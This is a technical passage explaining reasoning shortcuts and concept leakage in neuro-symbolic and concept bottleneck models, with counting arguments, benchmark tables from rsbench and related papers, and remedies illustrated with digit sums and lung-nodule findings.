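Reusing a detector is also risky. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A detector that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still always makes the car stop correctly. If engineers move the detector to an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

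### When labels and rules leave the concepts undetermined

Konstantinov and Utkin's network could recover a missing label from labelled concepts and a rule. Recovering concepts from labels is harder because many combinations of concepts can lead to the same label. Marconato and colleagues describe the problem with two functions. If g is the true combination of concepts in an image, α(g) is the combination that the detectors report, and β(g) is the label that the rules give for g. The model fits the data perfectly when

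β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

Correct detectors, for which α(g) = g, always meet this condition. Any other α that meets it is a shortcut, and training on labels alone does not favor the correct detectors over it. The analysis assumes that each image shows its concepts unambiguously and that the rules give exactly one label for each combination of concepts. The rule "IF spiculated THEN malignant" fails the second assumption because it gives no label when spicules are absent. It also constrains the concepts even less, since a detector that never reports spicules always satisfies it.

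The shortcuts can be counted. If n combinations lead to the same label, the detectors can report any of the n for each of them, which gives nⁿ possibilities. Multiplying these numbers over all labels gives the total, provided that every combination occurs in the data and that the detectors can learn any α:

| Rule for a positive label | Combinations per label | Readings that fit every label |
|---|---|---|
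| a or b but not both | 2 and 2 | 2² × 2² = 16 |
| spiculated or necrotic | 3 and 1 | 3³ × 1¹ = 27 |
| an odd number of three findings | 4 and 4 | 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 |

Only one reading in each row is correct. One of the 27 readings in the second row reports every malignant nodule as spiculated without necrosis. Since the table already assumes that every combination occurs, collecting more images of the same kind would not remove any of these readings. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) states the general result that if the rules give the same label for several combinations, even unlimited error-free data cannot guarantee correct concepts. A diagnosis with only two values therefore cannot by itself determine two or more yes-or-no concepts.

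Missing combinations in the training data make the problem worse. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on only three combinations of handwritten digits, each labelled with its sum: 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. A network that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 gets all three sums right.

The number of shortcuts that remain depends on the rules, the data, the training loss and the structure of the network. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of test tasks that includes a program developers can use to count shortcuts before training. The program considers only errors in which each reported concept depends on one true concept. With complete data, 6 readings fit the rule "all three findings are present", and 24 fit "an odd number of three findings". With a single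 training example, the count for the odd-number rule rises to 192. The count for the "all three" rule rises to 48 if the example is positive and to 336 if it is negative, because a negative label is compatible with seven of the eight combinations of findings.

### Labels and concepts side by side

Marconato and colleagues first tested whether networks learn shortcuts when the correct concepts would work equally well. They used the rule about whether an odd number of three findings is present, and gave the networks the true findings as input so there was no image to misread. They tested semantic loss, logic tensor networks and DeepProbLog, which computes a label's probability by adding up the probabilities of all concept combinations that lead to it. For each of the three methods, they trained networks until 30 predicted the labels almost perfectly. All 90 of these networks had learned a shortcut.

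The rsbench tests used images. Networks added handwritten digits in one task after training on only some pairs, compared patterns of coloured shapes in another, and chose safe actions in computer-generated traffic scenes in a third. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. Only the CBM received concept labels, and only for some concepts.

| Task | DeepProbLog: labels | DeepProbLog: concepts | Logic tensor networks: labels | Logic tensor networks: concepts | CBM: labels | CBM: concepts |
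|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | 94 | 6 | 66 | 5 | 89 | 44 |
| Coloured shapes | 87 | 25 | 77 | 35 | 36 | 59 |
| Traffic scenes | 80 | 49 | 82 | 46 | 60 | 61 |

The CBM had the best concept scores but poor label scores on the last two tasks. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the poor label scores to the model's weighted sum, which cannot express such complicated rules. When they changed the traffic rules to those for an ambulance, the label score fell from 80 to 62 for DeepProbLog, from 82 to 72 for logic tensor networks and from 60 to 45 for the CBM.

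A model can score low on concepts without having learned a shortcut. On real dashcam images with 21 concepts, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on labels and 39.4 on concepts. A version that learned its concepts entirely from concept labels scored only 60.3 on them. Shortcuts can therefore explain roughly 21 points of DeepProbLog's shortfall, and the rest probably comes from ordinary detection errors and poor annotations. The rsbench tasks were built to contain shortcuts, so these results do not show how common shortcuts are in medical models.

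Most medical CBMs learn from concept labels, which greatly reduces the risk of shortcuts. But one of the main reasons for adding expert rules is to reduce the number of concept labels needed, and shortcuts are most likely when those labels are missing.

### When the model also learns the rule

An ordinary CBM learns the rule that maps concepts to labels, so it can get both the concepts and the rule wrong and still predict the correct labels. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call this a joint reasoning shortcut. They do not count harmless renaming as an error. A model that reports "not spiculated" where an expert would report "spiculated" is acceptable if its learned rule reverses the value back.

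There are many more shortcuts when the model also learns the rule. For "spiculated or necrotic", 216 combinations of detectors and rule predict every label correctly. Eight of these are correct apart from renaming or reordering. The other 208 are joint shortcuts, compared with 26 shortcuts when the rule is fixed.

Concepts are identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly gives them the intended meaning. The 2025 paper proves that the concepts and the rule are identifiable, up to renaming, if no joint shortcut exists among models that give definite answers. The proof also requires that a model cannot gain by spreading its probability over several concept combinations.

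The experiments broadly agree with this theory. On sums of two digits, where the complete data allow no joint shortcut, a CBM without concept labels scored 98 on labels and 99 on concepts. When the label recorded only whether the sum was odd or even, the same kind of model scored 90 on labels and 9 on concepts. Giving DeepProbLog the correct rule raised the concept score only to 43, because the rule depends only on whether each digit is odd or even.

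Another test shows why a model may need both concept labels and a rule. The training pairs were odd-odd, even-even and odd-even, but never even-odd. A model can get all of these right by replacing each digit with 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then subtracting the second number from the first. For an even-odd pair, this gives −1 instead of 1. The paper measured label scores on the missing kind of pair after different kinds of training:

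| Extra training information | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, even-odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 |
| Correct concepts paired with labels, to teach the rule | 99 | 1 |
| Concept labels for the images | 97 | 40 |
| Both | 97 | 97 |

The model needed both the right rule and detectors that gave each digit its correct meaning. Teaching it the rule did not help while the detectors gave the digits other meanings.

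### Concept leakage

A reasoning shortcut gets the concept value wrong, while leakage can occur even when the value is right, if the concept's score carries extra information such as the nodule's size. If a detector scores small spiculated nodules 0.8 and large ones 0.95, its concept accuracy is still perfect.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that, in the worst case, one concept score could encode the whole image. Leakage helps a model most when the listed concepts do not fully determine the label, as with the clothing pictures that CREAM classified.

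Leakage also makes interventions unreliable. If a CBM passes raw scores to its label predictor, a person's entry of "spiculated" must be converted to a score. Developers usually use a high training score, such as the 95th percentile. If high scores also indicate large nodules, the label predictor then treats the nodule as large as well as spiculated.

The paper's alternative, the minimal CBM, adds a third term to the training loss:

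label loss + β × concept loss + γ × (score − target)².

The target score depends only on the recorded concept: 3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent. Pulling the scores of all spiculated nodules towards the same target removes the differences that could reveal the nodules' size. A correction can then use the target itself. The method requires concept labels, and removing the extra information may reduce label accuracy if the concept list is incomplete.

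Rounding each concept to yes or no, as the Concept Rule Learner does, is a simpler remedy for leakage, but it does not prevent reasoning shortcuts. The inverted detectors at the start of this section, for example, are a shortcut even though they output only yes or no.

### Adding concept labels

In Marconato and colleagues' theory, labelling every concept in every combination removes all shortcuts, but *Measuring What Matters* points out that a task with m concepts then needs m times the annotation work. The paper also lists subjective concepts as a problem in eight of the ten most commonly used datasets for concept models. A detector trained on labels for such concepts learns the annotators' interpretation, which another expert may not share.

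A few labels can be enough in principle. In Marconato and colleagues' second set of digit sums, the training pairs combined even digits with even ones and odd digits with odd ones:

- 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8
- 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9.

A network can read the even digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and the odd digits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 6, 8, 0, 2 and 4, without changing any sum. Labels for only 4 and 9 would rule out every incorrect reading. The table shows the results in practice. The entropy penalty encourages a network to use all ten digits equally often.

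| Added to training | DeepProbLog: labels | DeepProbLog: concepts | Semantic loss: labels | Semantic loss: concepts | Logic tensor networks: labels | Logic tensor networks: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty | 98.1 | 0.1 | 99.4 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Both | 91.9 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |

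The labels should have been enough, but training on them alone did not find the correct reading. The entropy penalty rules out readings that use some digits twice and others never, which leaves only the correct reading and the one described above that swaps even and odd digits. The labels then distinguish between those two. An entropy penalty suits digits that are equally common, but it could do harm with a rare medical finding, because it would push the detector to report the finding too often.

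*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses labelled examples as prototypes for the concepts. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 4 to 96 on a similar task with even and odd digits, and from 25 to 94 on the coloured shapes. The method's theory assumes that examples of a concept cluster in the network's internal representation. That is plausible for a handwritten 4, but spiculated nodules vary more and radiologists disagree about them, so one example would probably not be enough.

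### Several tasks and separate detectors

Training the same detectors on several tasks leaves fewer readings that work for all of them. In the three pairs of digits above, reading both 0 and 2 as 1 gives the right sum, 2, but the wrong product, 1 instead of 0. If the network learns only products, it can read 2 as any digit, because 2 is paired only with 0. Requiring both sums and products to be correct leaves only the correct reading.

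| Training labels | DeepProbLog: concepts | Semantic loss: concepts | Logic tensor networks: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Products | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The extra task needed no concept labels. In medicine, a second task would still need its own recorded outcome for each patient and a reliable rule connecting that outcome to the same findings. It would not help if its rule treated the findings in the same symmetrical way.

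A network that processes two digits together can swap them, reporting 3 + 1 as 1 + 3. Applying the same detector to each digit separately prevents this without extra labels. In Marconato and colleagues' tests with complete data, it reduced the share of networks with shortcuts to zero. Shortcuts still occurred with the even and odd digits, although all the networks in the table processed each digit separately.

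This remedy would fully resolve only one of the two examples at the start of this section. If one detector received only the nodule's margin and the other only its interior, they could not swap spicules and necrosis. With enough variety in the data, the "or" rule would then determine both concepts. Under "a or b but not both", however, both detectors could still invert their findings without breaking the rule. The remedy also requires the concepts to occupy different parts of the image, which many medical findings do not.

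### Making the model uncertain

If none of these remedies is possible, a model can at least show which concepts remain ambiguous. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train several networks one after another. Each must predict the labels correctly under the rules, but training also rewards it for predicting different concepts from earlier networks. BEARS then averages their concept probabilities. If one network classifies both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, and another classifies both as pedestrians, the average gives each concept a probability of one half. A green light, which both networks classify correctly, keeps a high probability.

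The paper measures calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On digit sums in which the labels determined only the digit 0, DeepProbLog's calibration error was 69% for concepts but only 2% for labels, so a user could not have detected the problem with the concepts from the model's confidence in its labels. BEARS reduced the calibration error for concepts to 37%, while an ordinary ensemble, which does not push its networks towards different concepts, reduced it to 64%. On the real driving images, BEARS reduced it from 84% to 58%.

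These errors are still large, and BEARS does not correct the concepts. Training time grows with the number of networks, and the experiments used 5 to 10. Even if all the networks agree, they may have missed another reading that fits the data. BEARS is more useful for deciding which concepts people should label. On the coloured shapes, choosing the most uncertain objects to label raised concept accuracy above 90% after 50 requests. Accuracy levelled off at about 75% when objects were chosen at random or by DeepProbLog's own confidence.

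### Why obeying a rule is not evidence about a concept

Obeying the rules is evidence that a concept detector works only if obedience is more likely when the detector works than when it doesn't. A hard output layer always obeys its rules, whether the detectors are right, inverted or swapped, so its compliance provides no evidence about them. If a soft rule is correct, a violation shows that a concept or the label is wrong, but compliance shows only that the model's outputs are consistent with each other.

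The same limit applies to formal verification, which proves that a model has a stated property. A proof that the model always predicts "malignant" when its spiculation output is positive does not show whether that output detects spicules. A displayed explanation can mislead in the same way, since it may combine a correct diagnosis and a correct rule with a finding the patient does not have.

To test the detectors, developers need to compare their outputs with findings that people have recorded on new cases. Suppose the spicule detector has learned to detect necrosis, and the necrosis detector has learned to detect spicules. Both still give the right answer whenever a nodule has both findings or neither. If 190 of 200 test nodules fit that description, each detector will be 95% accurate. Only the ten nodules with exactly one finding can reveal the error.
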